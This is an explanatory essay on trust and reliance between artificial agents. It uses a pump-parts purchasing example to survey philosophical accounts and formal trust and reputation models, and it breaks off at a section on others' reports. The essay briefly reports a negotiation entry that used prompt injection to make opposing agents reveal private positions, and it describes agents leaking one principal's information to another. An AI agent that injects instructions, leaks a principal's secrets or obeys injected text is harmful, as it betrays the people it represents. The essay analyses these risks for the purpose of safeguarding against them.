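# Trust and trustworthiness between artificial agents, and how their reliance on one another can be governed

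## What it means for one artificial agent to rely on another

Computer scientists and philosophers who study trust between artificial agents ask under what conditions one program or robot can sensibly depend on another that it does not supervise. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs affect one another's behaviour, have worked on this question for decades. It has become more important in practice because companies now let agents built on large language models write software, answer customers and negotiate contracts.

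For example, a pump manufacturer needs 100 machined parts, and its purchasing agent, a program, finds a supplier whose sales agent is also a program. The supplier's agent offers to deliver in three weeks if the buyer pays in advance. The buyer's agent has to decide whether to place the order, though it cannot look inside the supplier's agent, visit the workshop or watch the work.

AI agents already make deals for firms and individuals. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators that close binding deals with suppliers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with agents on both sides of each sale, copies of the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. In a week the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving them. The participants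 were colleagues who later met to swap the goods, so when a seller's agent promised a snowboard, a co-worker was there to hand it over. Strangers in different firms lack that assurance, and so far few firms have let their agents deal with one another under those conditions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government. They found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design and limit the agents that deal with outsiders to narrow tasks.

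### The terms

An artificial agent is software or a robot that acts on its own toward a goal and adapts to what it encounters. The boundary is not sharp. Reid and colleagues count chess engines and rule-based automation as narrow agents, while *Trust and Cooperation*, an essay by a roboticist, excludes the nodes of a computer network because, although they update their routing tables, they have too little freedom to decide. The essay also sets aside an older meaning of "agent", someone who acts for somebody else. The purchasing program is an agent in both senses, and the pump manufacturer is its principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. Words such as "decide" and "judge" describe what these programs do and do not imply understanding or intent. Reid and colleagues attach the same caution to "plan" and "negotiate".

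Reliance means acting in a way that succeeds only if another agent does its part. The buyer's agent relies on the supplier's agent when it pays and books time on the assembly line for the week the parts are due. The buyer's agent is the trustor, and the supplier's agent is the trustee. An agent can rely on another without thinking well of it. If only one firm makes the part, the buyer may order from that firm despite thinking poorly of it, and inspect every crate. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls such cases "reliance without trust".

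Checking means using resources to find out whether another agent's work or claim is right, for example by opening the crates, measuring a sample or calling a former customer.

Trust is reliance based on a judgement that the trustee is trustworthy, so the trustor checks the trustee less than it would check a stranger. Definitions stress different parts of this. Castelfranchi and colleagues, quoted in *Building Knowledge Graphs About Political Agents in the Age of Misinformation* (2019), describe trust as "a complex attitude of an agent x towards another agent y" that leads x to rely on y for some goal. Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, stresses reduced supervision. *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises her account as one in which the trustor delegates an action and then supervises the trustee only to a limited extent. Researchers dispute whether machines can trust in the full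 sense or can only rely, and Durante (2010), in *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, set out the two positions as rival hypotheses.

People have reason to build agents that trust because trust reduces the need for supervision. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats trust as an economic matter, since an agent that mistrusts a promise has to monitor and verify it. On this account, the trustor first uses its past dealings with the other agent to estimate how dependable that agent is. If the estimate clears a threshold, the trustor then decides how often to check. Trust therefore comes in degrees. A buyer's agent that inspects one crate in ten trusts the supplier more than one that inspects every second crate, and an agent with complete trust would not inspect any.

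Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual ability and disposition to do a given kind of task as expected, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the trustor, from trustworthiness, a property of the trustee. Research on trust between people commonly divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence toward the trustor and integrity, as *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) recounts. In the example, ability means that the workshop can hold the tolerances and that its agent quotes dates the workshop can meet. Disposition means that the supplier ships the parts even when it would earn more by withholding them.

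### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

Simple arithmetic shows that a supplier would often earn more that way. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargain over a wholesale contract that fixes a quantity q and a payment T. The buyer's expected profit is r·E[min(D, q)] − T, where r is the revenue per unit sold and min(D, q) is the number of units sold, which is the smaller of demand D and the quantity ordered. The seller's profit is T − cq, where c, the production cost per unit, is 30. If they fail to agree, both get zero.

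These formulas treat the goods as delivered once the agents have agreed, which suits a study of bargaining, but the pump manufacturer cannot assume delivery. Suppose its agent pays 7,000 for the 100 parts and expects to earn 10,000 from them. The manufacturer gains 3,000 if the parts arrive and loses 7,000 if they don't. Each part costs the supplier 30 to make and ship, so it earns 4,000 by filling the order and 7,000 by keeping the money and making nothing. Leaving aside lawsuits and future business, the supplier earns 3,000 more on this order by cheating.

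The buyer's agent can trust or not, and the supplier's agent can deserve it or not, so there are four combinations.

| | The supplier's agent is trustworthy | The supplier's agent is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent trusts it | Warranted trust: a gain of 3,000, with little spent on checking | Misplaced trust: a loss of up to 7,000, plus the cost of finding out late |
| The buyer's agent does not trust it | Missed cooperation: a forgone gain of 3,000 | Warranted distrust: no loss on the order, but the cost of looking elsewhere |

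Misplaced trust is the expensive outcome. The buyer loses 7,000 on an order that never arrives and gains 3,000 on a good one, so one loss cancels the gain from more than two good orders. Ordering makes sense only if the chance of delivery exceeds 70 per cent, the point at which 10,000 times that chance equals the 7,000 paid. Faulty parts can do more damage than missing ones, because a buyer's agent that trusts its supplier inspects less, and a faulty batch may end up in finished pumps before anyone notices.

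On a single order, missed cooperation does less harm than being cheated. However, a buyer's agent that pays a cheat finds out within weeks, while it never learns that an honest supplier it turned away would have delivered the parts. An agent that learns only from its own losses will therefore tend to grow more suspicious than the facts justify. The rejected supplier also loses its 4,000. *Trust and Cooperation* describes the same harm across whole societies, where a general loss of trust makes people less willing to cooperate and leaves everyone with fewer resources.

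Even warranted distrust costs something. The buyer's agent has spent effort on a supplier it will not use, and the pumps still need parts.

A single delivery does not settle which cell a case belongs in, because a trustworthy supplier can fail to deliver after a workshop fire, and an untrustworthy one can deliver when it happens to suit it. The reason for the trust also matters. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which deals with people's trust in AI systems, calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. By that stricter test, a buyer's agent that picks an excellent supplier because of a charming message has been lucky, since the same kind of message from a dishonest supplier would also persuade it.

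Language-model agents seem to respond to each other's manner. PYMNTS reports on research by Jared Curhan, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that agents designed to be warm consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. The finding is about bargaining, where it may be sensible to walk away from a ruthless counterpart. But a program can easily produce a friendly tone, so the tone is poor evidence that it will deliver the goods it promised.

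The manufacturer should want calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the trustee's actual trustworthiness. Trusting all agents more would reduce missed cooperation but increase misplaced trust.

### Trustworthy at what

An agent has to calibrate its trust in another agent separately for each task. Suppose the supplier has delivered 500 orders on time. Its agent, which also serves a rival pump maker, now asks for technical drawings and a sales forecast so it can quote for a new part. The 500 deliveries are good evidence that the next order will arrive on time, but almost no evidence about whether the agent will keep the drawings from the rival.

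A supplier's agent can leak a buyer's information even if the supplier is not malicious. Developers typically train language models to serve one user in one context, as Reid and colleagues note, and the models do not reliably keep several parties' information separate. Material from one principal can then appear in work for another, a failure they call context leakage. An outsider can also cause a leak deliberately. In the negotiations that PYMNTS describes, one high-scoring entry got opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions through prompt injection, which means inserting text that a language model treats as an instruction. Such a position may be the buyer's most valuable secret. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, only the buyer knows its own demand, and a seller that learned it could set its price to match. A sensible purchasing agent might therefore order standard parts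 from this supplier with little checking but refuse to send it the forecast.

The evidence a trustor needs also depends on how it relies on the trustee. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software patch written by an AI agent. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the patch mainly needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it does not. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the severity of a possible failure matters most, because a subtle fault will stay hidden until the software breaks in use. The agent's consistency also matters more, because it will make the next such decision unsupervised. Similarly, a manufacturer needs weaker evidence about a supplier if it inspects the parts before assembly.

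Often the trustor is also relying on agents it has never dealt with. The supplier's agent may have promised a date based on what a foundry's agent told it, and the buyer's agent takes on that risk without having seen it. Pranav V and colleagues observe this in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which a team of language-model agents writes software together. Each agent's output becomes the next agent's input with little examination of its meaning, so an early mistake can end up in the final code and its tests.

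### What the supplier's agent consists of

A present-day agent is made of several parts, although the discussion so far has treated the supplier's agent as a single thing with a fixed character. The central part is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Reid and colleagues divide the software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the harness feeds the result back to the model as new input. It may also stop at set points for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model its tools, its memory and its access to other services. When a purchase enquiry arrives, the supplier's agent might look up the stock through one tool, recall the customer's last order from memory, draft a quotation and send it through another tool.

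Nearly every piece of this can change after the supplier has put the agent to work:

- The model. The supplier or its software vendor can swap in a newer or cheaper one, or train the existing one further.
- The standing instructions. A sales manager can rewrite them in an afternoon, for instance to put large customers first when stock runs short.
- The harness. An update can remove the point at which a person used to approve delivery dates.
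- The tools and permissions. These can grow while the agent is running, as Reid and colleagues point out, for example when a counterparty supplies a link to a new service.
- The memory. Each deal adds to it, and what one customer tells the agent may colour its dealings with the next.
- The running copies. One design can run as many instances, each with its own context, and an agent may start further agents to help it.

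The supplier's staff or its vendor makes some of these changes. A self-modifying agent can make some itself by altering its program, weights (the learned numbers inside the model), memory or instructions.

Anthropic's market shows how much changing only an agent's underlying model can affect its bargaining. In two of four parallel runs, the company randomly assigned each participant either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, and left the participant's instructions unchanged. The same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Across items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, while the median price in the market was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and people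 with the weaker agent did not notice that they were doing worse. This was a pilot among volunteers from one company, and skill at bargaining is different from keeping promises. Still, anyone who dealt with the same participant's agent in both runs could have faced a different model under the same name.

The pump manufacturer's decision raises three questions. How can its agent judge whether to trust another agent with the task, given only a record, some claims and a limited budget for checking? How can that judgement stay valid when the other agent's model, instructions or memories may change before the parts are due? And if every agent in a market judged the others correctly, would the results be good for the people they serve? The answers depend partly on whether the two agents have a common owner, a shared set of rules or no authority above them.

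## Whether machines can trust one another or only rely

Most engineers would say that a purchasing program trusts a supplier's program if it judges that program trustworthy and therefore pays it in advance with little checking. Pranav V and colleagues use the word even more loosely, for any case in which one AI agent relies on another's output. Many philosophers would say that the purchasing program only relies on the supplier's program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts treat trust as reliance plus something more, though philosophers disagree about what must be added. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on one another, but no such agreement that they can trust artefacts. Some writers think only persons can receive genuine trust, so they call it a category mistake to speak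 of trusting an artificial agent.

The dispute matters in practice because a buyer can inspect, insure or replace anything it relies on, but blame, promises and penalties work only on a trustee that responds to them.

### The argument that machines only rely

The case against trust between machines runs as follows:

1. A trustee can betray the trustor. Something the trustor merely relies on can only disappoint it.
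2. A trustee can betray only if the trustor was counting on its goodwill, or if it was under moral pressure to keep faith.
3. Artificial agents have no goodwill and feel no moral pressure.
4. So nobody, human or machine, can trust an artificial agent. One can only rely on it.

The contrast between betrayal and disappointment comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, and so accepting that one is vulnerable to ill will one does not expect. A shopper who has heard of food being poisoned may keep buying food because she counts on new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, which is reliance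 without trust.

It is also doubtful that a machine can trust. To trust the supplier, the buyer's agent would have to count on the supplier's goodwill, and a program may only be able to predict what the supplier will do.

Philosophers have contested the premises. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Paul Faulkner's distinction between affective and predictive trust. Affective trust includes the expectation that the trustee ought to be dependable and will be dependable for that reason. Predictive trust is only reliance plus a belief that the trustee will do what is expected. Faulkner counts predictive trust as a real kind of trust even though it cannot be betrayed, and a purchasing program could presumably have it.

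Katherine Hawley, in the same article, replaces goodwill with commitment. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, that person relies on the colleague without trusting her. If the two have agreed to eat together, the case starts to look like trust, and the colleague owes an apology if she brings nothing. By this standard the order for pump parts looks more like trust, since the supplier's agent has offered delivery in three weeks. But the commitment is arguably the supplier's, and its agent only passed it on. Karen Jones holds that only things with wills can be trusted, in a sense of "wills" broad enough to include firms and government bodies. Her view suggests a sensible description of the order, in which the manufacturer can trust the supplier and feel betrayed by it, while the manufacturer's software merely relies on the supplier's software.

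Taddeo's paper presents the point about moral pressure as an objection by Helen Nissenbaum, who doubts that trust can develop where people never meet and feel less social pressure. Nissenbaum's *Securing Trust Online* (2001) is about people who deal with one another through the Web. She limits her discussion to trustees with intentions, motives, interests or reasons, and uses the word "confidence" for trust in hardware and software. She sets such systems aside for practical reasons and does not argue that trust in them is impossible.

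Her doubts still carry over to software agents. People online can hide who they are, so others cannot connect one dealing with the next or hold them to account. People also lack the ordinary signs of what a stranger is like, as when a thirteen-year-old boy in New Jersey bid $3.2 million in eBay auctions in 1999. Roles and norms are unclear too, so nobody can be sure what counts as cheating or who will step in when it happens. A purchasing agent facing an unknown sales agent has all of these problems.

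Security engineers propose to solve these problems with access controls, identity checks and surveillance. Nissenbaum replies that such measures, if they worked perfectly, would replace trust with certainty. A person next to a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe but does not trust him. She quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who thinks nothing is lost, because trust is only an imperfect substitute for information. Posner is surely right about the pump manufacturer, which wants parts and has no use for the relationship. Nissenbaum's other points matter more to the manufacturer. To get certainty, people must restrict whom they deal with and what they may do together. Security also keeps outsiders out but does little about those with legitimate access, which the manufacturer has already given the supplier's agent.

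### Whether a program can be predictable and still be trusted

Durante defends the hypothesis that trust can apply to artificial agents, because predictability is only one value among others and trust does not require human contact. The rival hypothesis is that only reliance applies to them, because people want such agents to be fully predictable and because trust requires a human relation.

Durante's main reason is that trust requires some information about the trustee, but not full information. A trustor that knew exactly what the trustee would do would face no risk and so would not need trust. Agents that keep adapting to one another are never that predictable, so they still need it. The computer scientists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, whom Durante quotes, would rather have agents that are "boringly predictable". On Durante's account, other agents could only rely on such an agent, not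 trust it, though this would hardly matter to a buyer.

Durante then considers several things that a machine trustee seems to lack. One is autonomy, since a program only follows rules. He borrows a reply from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that whether a program is autonomous depends on the level at which one describes it. Someone who reads the code sees rules, while a user without access to the code sees something that interacts, adapts and could have acted otherwise. This reply awkwardly makes trust depend on the observer's ignorance, because publishing the code would end the trust without changing the agent. The difficulty is smaller for agents built on language models, since even someone with all of a model's weights cannot simply read off what it will do.

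A program also feels no remorse. Durante suggests that a public record can stand in for remorse, because if a third party traces, stores and publicizes the agent's failures, the effect resembles a public admission. The record warns the next buyer, but unlike remorse, it gives no sign that the agent will behave better.

Durante's treatment of sanctions is more useful. A sanction can be defined without the emotion of fear, as a loss that lowers the agent's probability of acting. Each broken promise reduces the agent's success rate, until the system stops it from acting. Durante does not distinguish between two ways this could work. The system may simply remove bad agents, in which case the agents themselves need not respond to anything. Or the agent may take the future loss into account when it decides whether to keep a promise, and only then does it respond to sanctions as a person or a firm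 does.

### Taddeo's definition

Taddeo replies with a definition of trust that requires no feelings on either side. It applies to artificial agents, which she takes to have no mental states and assumes to be fully rational, meaning that each has consistent preferences and always picks the option it most prefers. In one of her examples, a surveillance drone's data-collecting system passes video to a broadcast system and depends on that system not to damage the video or send it to the wrong users.

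The definition starts from trustworthiness, which the trustor measures by dividing the number of times the other agent has succeeded at a similar task by the number of times it has tried. The trustor then compares the result with a threshold. A supplier's agent that has delivered 500 of 520 orders on time scores about 0.96 and passes a threshold of 0.9. The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can calculate it from the average performance in their system. Taddeo places it above that average. It must also exceed a minimum that depends on how well the trustor would do by itself. If the manufacturer's own workshop would finish the parts on time in eight cases out of ten, for the same gain, a supplier needs to score more than 0.8.

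The minimum makes sense, but tying the threshold to the average has an odd result. If agents in a market succeed 98 per cent of the time on average, a buyer would have to withhold trust from one that succeeds 97 per cent of the time, even if the task needs a far lower rate.

Each score applies to one kind of task. An agent with no record at that task scores nothing, so others may deal with it but cannot trust it yet. Taddeo compares two agents in this position to Crusoe and Friday, who begin without trust and develop it from the results of their dealings. But the trustee may have earned its record with anyone, so a buyer can trust a supplier on their first order together.

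Trust itself, which Taddeo calls e-trust, enters at the next step. Suppose the trustor chooses the trustee because of its score and lets it do the work. The trustor then saves effort twice over, because it does not perform the task and does not supervise the agent that does. E-trust is the property that their dealing has when it saves the trustor effort in this way. Taddeo describes it as a second-order property of a first-order relation. Purchasing is a first-order relation, because it holds between a buyer and a seller. E-trust is second-order because it belongs to the purchasing and changes how the purchasing goes. She writes this as

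T(P(A, B, g)),

where P is the relation in which buyer A purchases good g from seller B, and T is e-trust, applied to that purchase.

### The honest seller as lawyer

Taddeo argues that trust attaches to another relation between two agents, such as a purchase. Most earlier writers treated it as a separate relation between the two agents, T(A, B), alongside the purchase. Taddeo objects that if trust were not tied to a particular action, a buyer who trusted a seller would trust it with every task. Someone who trusted an eBay seller to send the goods would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut. One might answer that the buyer only trusts the seller to sell honestly. Taddeo replies that the trust then covers all the honest sales between the two, and so still attaches to a relation of selling.

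The argument refutes the idea that trust in a seller covers everything, but it doesn't show that trust is second-order, because treating trust as a three-place relation solves the problem more simply. Baier describes trust this way, with A trusting B with some valued thing C, and Hawley similarly speaks of two people and a task. A buyer can then trust a seller with delivery without trusting them with legal advice, and the trust is still first-order. Even the two-place relation T(A, B) need not have the absurd consequence that the buyer trusts the seller to plead cases in court. Hawley reads it as relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments they have, and an eBay seller has made no commitment to do that.

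Taddeo's version does offer something to measure. If trust saves the trustor effort, an engineer can look for it in how much time and computing power the trustor uses. The idea has lasted. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) cites Taddeo's paper and models trust as reduced monitoring. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* also ties trust to less checking.

Philosophers who follow Baier can accept part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Both sides therefore agree that close supervision and trust are incompatible, but they disagree about whether a good record and light supervision are enough for trust. In Baier's own example of reliance without trust, Kant's neighbours relied on his excellent record and saved themselves the trouble of checking the time, which is very close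 to e-trust.

Taddeo defines a kind of trust that machines can have by dropping the requirement that trust be open to betrayal in Baier's sense, so she has not refuted the argument that machines can only rely on one another. She grants that trust involves more than rational choice, and Ess notes in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* that Taddeo regards rational trust among machines as trust only in a limited sense of the word.

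### A formula for the level of trust

Taddeo also proposes a way to calculate how much trust a relation contains:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the share of its resources that the trustor spends on supervising the trustee or, at the extreme, on doing the job in its place, and y is the level of trust. As x goes from 0 to 1, 1 − 2x goes from 1 to −1, and cubing it keeps its sign. If a trustor spends a quarter of its resources on supervision, 1 − 2x is 0.5 and the level of trust is 0.5³ = 0.125. Taddeo uses the cube as the standard case but allows other odd powers, so the table also shows the fifth power.

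| Share spent on supervision (x) | 1 − 2x | Level of trust, third power | Level of trust, fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Positive values represent trust, zero represents a neutral relation, and negative values represent distrust. One merit of the scheme is that it includes distrust on the same scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Jones describes a neutral space between trust and distrust. The cubic curve has something similar, since a trustor that spends between 40 and 60 per cent of its resources on supervision gets a value within 0.008 of zero.

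The power is meant to reflect the setting, including how urgent the task is and how friendly the surroundings are. Taddeo assigns higher powers to friendlier settings, where agents supervise one another less and a given amount of supervision is therefore a stronger sign of low trust. The table shows this at x = 0.25, where the level drops from 0.125 to 0.031. Above x = 0.5, however, a higher power brings the level closer to zero. The same heavy supervision therefore counts as milder distrust in a friendly setting than in a hostile one, although by Taddeo's reasoning it should count as stronger distrust.

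The larger problem is that Taddeo stipulates the curve. She appeals to the minimax rule, which minimises the worst possible loss, but that rule does not produce a cubic, and she offers no measurements. A straight line from 1 to −1 would fit her reasoning just as well. Under the cubic, raising supervision from nothing to a tenth of the trustor's resources lowers trust by almost 0.5, while raising it from 40 to 60 per cent lowers trust by 0.016. Nothing in the paper supports so large a difference. At most, the formula ranks cases by trust, with less supervision meaning more trust.

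The formula can even get the order wrong, because an agent may skip supervision for reasons that have nothing to do with the trustee. In Taddeo's own example, one bank customer has read reviews, met an employee and seen her bills paid on time, while another picks a bank at random because he does not want to think about bills. Neither supervises the bank, so x is 0 and y is 1 for both. Taddeo counts both as trust, because her looser definition for people leaves open how the trustor judges trustworthiness. Her definition for artificial agents requires a rational choice based on the record, which the careless customer has not made, yet the formula gives him the same score. A purchasing agent with only a minute of computing time left before a deadline will also score 1, because it will check nothing.

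The formula can also make the opposite error, indicating distrust where the agent has never judged the other untrustworthy. A cautious agent may watch a newcomer closely only because the newcomer is unfamiliar. To infer trust from spending on supervision, one has to know what the same agent would spend if it had learned nothing about the trustee. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) does something similar for language models, comparing each model with a version that carries no memory from one game to the next.

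### Eight kinds of trust and the doubt about rationality

Taddeo can set carelessness aside only because she assumes that artificial agents are rational. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf challenged this assumption in *Developing artificial agents worthy of trust* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2011), pointing out that a developer may try to build a rational agent and fail. The assumption is even more doubtful if the agent can change its own program after deployment.

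Language-model agents have made the doubt more pressing. Taddeo thought trust between machines was easier to analyse than trust between people because designers set an artificial agent's criteria, or the rules by which it learns them, and so know exactly how it decides. Nobody knows exactly how a large language model decides. In the negotiations that PYMNTS described, inserted text got opposing agents to reveal their private positions, which is not how Taddeo's ideal choosers would behave.

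Grodzinsky and her co-authors leave open whether machines really trust. They aim to describe behaviour that looks to an outside observer as if it rested on trust, and they avoid claiming that a program experiences trust as a person does. They use TRUST, in capitals, for a broad notion that covers people and machines. They divide it into eight kinds, according to whether the trustor is human (H) or artificial (A), whether the trustee is human or artificial, and whether the two communicate in each other's physical presence (P) or electronically (E). Each kind has a three-letter label.

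| | Human trusts human | Human trusts machine | Machine trusts human | Machine trusts machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In physical presence | HHP: the traditional case | HAP: a person and a robot in the same place | AHP: a robot and a person in the same place | AAP: two robots that meet and use sign language |
| Electronically | HHE: two people who deal online | HAE: a person and a web bot | AHE: a web bot and a person | AAE: two web bots |

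Most philosophical writing on trust concerns the top left cell. The three authors acknowledge that the labels leave out a great deal. HHP, for example, covers both a small child who trusts her mother to feed her and a worker who trusts an employer to pay him. The authors therefore add a second step, in which the developer describes the social and technical setting of the two parties and of their communication.

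The classification works well as a checklist for developers. For example, a designer who knows that the other party is a machine can use an exchange much too fast for a person to follow. The classification also shows that an ordinary transaction can involve several kinds of trust. The pump order involves AAE trust between the two programs, HHE trust between the firms' managers, and HAE trust because each manager trusts a program to act for the firm. If the buyer's agent cannot tell whether a person or a program is answering its messages, it cannot determine which category applies.

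Grodzinsky and her two co-authors hold that the less a trustor knows about the trustee, the greater the risk and the more trust it needs. This differs sharply from Taddeo's view that a trustor with no knowledge of the trustee's performance cannot trust it at all. The conflict is mostly about words, because Grodzinsky and her co-authors describe how much trust a situation demands, while Taddeo describes when the evidence justifies giving it.

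### What turns on the word

Talking about trust in machines carries risks, and so does talking only about reliance. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* warns that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to see it as human. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, finds that some prominent arguments against applying the word "trust" to non-agents are inconclusive, and adds that a narrow account of trust also restricts people's ability to distrust such things. That is a real loss if a manager who thinks a sales program deserves distrust can only call it unreliable.

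It helps designers of safeguards to know what each safeguard requires of the trustee. Durante describes three ways a concert producer can deal with a band that might let her down. She can sign a contract that compensates her, prevent failure by having the band mime to a recording, or count on the band's own wish to prove itself live, which is the only option that depends on the band's attitude.

The pump manufacturer has similar options, and several of them work even if machines can only rely on one another. It can inspect the crates, keep a second supplier in reserve or buy insurance. It can also pay the 7,000 to a third party that releases the money only when the parts arrive, so a supplier's agent that never delivers gains nothing. These measures don't require the other program to have goodwill or respond to penalties.

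Monitoring a program is easier to justify than monitoring a person. Nissenbaum cites research in which monitoring weakened people's own motivation to behave well and sometimes produced the conduct it was meant to prevent. Monitoring can't weaken that motivation in an agent that lacks it, though the people who run the agent may still resent the intrusion.

A penalty is different, because it deters only an agent that takes it into account. If the supplier is certain to pay a penalty of 3,500 for keeping the money, cheating brings it 3,500 and filling the order 4,000, so an agent that weighs the penalty will deliver. A market operator can test whether an agent responds to penalties by raising the penalty and watching whether the agent breaks fewer promises, without deciding whether the agent fears anything. If the agent does not respond, the penalty has to fall on the supplier, which can rewrite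 the agent's instructions or withdraw the agent.

Appeals to conscience require the most of the trustee. Parents sometimes give a teenager an important task before he or she has earned it, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more reliable. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it makes sense only if the trustee changes in response to being trusted. A manufacturer that paid an untested sales program in advance in the same hope would be risking 7,000 on a disposition that nobody has shown the program to have. Likewise, an apology from such a program is no evidence about how it will handle the next order unless someone has also corrected the fault.

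## Judging trustworthiness from past behaviour and from others' reports

Taddeo's trustor divides an agent's successes by its attempts and compares the result with a threshold. A supplier's agent that has delivered its only order therefore scores higher than one that has delivered 48 orders out of 50. The rule also doesn't help a buyer decide whether to believe other buyers' reports about a supplier. Computer scientists have worked on both problems since the 1990s.

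### From an estimate to a decision

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, represents trust as a number, using arithmetic simple enough to put into a program. The values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including 1. Marsh leaves out 1 because it would mean blind trust, and someone who trusts blindly has stopped weighing the evidence.

An agent x calculates how much it trusts agent y in a situation α as

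T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y)

U is what x stands to gain, on a scale from −1 to 1, and I is how important the situation is to x, from 0 to 1. T̂ is x's general estimate of y, based on the dealings x remembers. A realist averages its earlier trust values, an optimist takes the highest and a pessimist takes the lowest.

Agent x cooperates if the result exceeds a cooperation threshold:

threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + T̂_x(y)) × I_x(α)

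In Marsh's example, two agents, y and z, each have to move a piece of furniture too heavy for one. Agent y puts the gain from moving its piece at 0.8, the importance at 0.5 and its estimate of z at 0.63, so its trust in z is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252. It puts the risk of damage at 0.4 and z's competence at 0.7, so the threshold is 0.4 ÷ (0.7 + 0.63) × 0.5 = 0.150. Since its trust is above the threshold, y accepts z's help.

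In a second case, y's estimate of z is low, at 0.25, and the job is more important, at 0.85. Trust is 0.17, below the threshold of 0.243, so y refuses. If the furniture has to be moved anyway, y can set up what Marsh calls a safety net, such as moving each piece a little at a time in turn. A pump manufacturer could similarly limit its loss to 700 by ordering and paying for ten parts at a time.

The formulas have a flaw that is hard to see in these figures. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. As long as importance and competence plus T̂ are both above zero, x cooperates exactly when U × T̂ × (competence + T̂) is greater than the risk. In the second case the left side is 0.21 and the risk is 0.3, so y would refuse whatever the job's importance. Marsh also gives a threshold for urgent jobs that divides by importance instead of multiplying by it, so importance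 does affect the decision there.

Marsh identified other faults. If x distrusts y completely and expects the worst possible outcome, the two negative numbers multiply to give high trust. If distrust exactly offsets competence, the threshold becomes infinite. He suggested that later versions might remove trust from the threshold formula.

A more basic problem for the pump manufacturer is that averaging earlier trust values does not give an agent a number to start from after, say, 48 deliveries and two failures. Marsh chose the inputs to illustrate the method.

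### Turning a record into a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, calculate that number from the counts alone. Suppose a supplier delivers each order with some fixed probability p, which the buyer does not know. Before it has any evidence, the buyer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, it weights each value by how well that value explains the record, which is in proportion to

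p^s × (1 − p)^f

Statisticians call the resulting curve a beta distribution. Its average is the buyer's estimate of the chance that the next order will arrive:

(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

In effect, the buyer starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For 48 successes and 2 failures, the estimate is 49 ÷ 52, or about 0.94. The table applies the formula to the pump order, where the manufacturer pays 7,000 for parts that will earn it 10,000.

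| Record | Successes ÷ attempts | Beta estimate | Expected profit on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orders yet | undefined | 0.50 | −2,000 |
| 1 of 1 delivered | 1.00 | 0.67 | −333 |
| 2 of 2 delivered | 1.00 | 0.75 | 500 |
| 7 of 8 delivered | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| 48 of 50 delivered | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2,423 |

One success in one attempt must count for less than 48 in 50 because it could easily be luck. A supplier that delivers only half its orders has an even chance of delivering the first one, but only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering at least 48 of the first 50. A failure on the next attempt would also lower the estimate much more for the short record, from 0.67 to 0.50, than for the long one, from 0.94 to 0.92.

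The starting estimate of 0.5 is an assumption. It is too low for a new supplier in a market where nearly every supplier delivers, and too high in a market full of frauds. The choice of starting estimate hardly matters with 50 orders on record, but with two it can determine whether the supplier is trusted. The method also assumes that p stays fixed, which fails if someone replaces the supplier's model between orders.

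Jøsang and Ismail let a buyer record a partly satisfactory deal, such as one in which good parts arrived late, as half a success and half a failure.

### Using what others report

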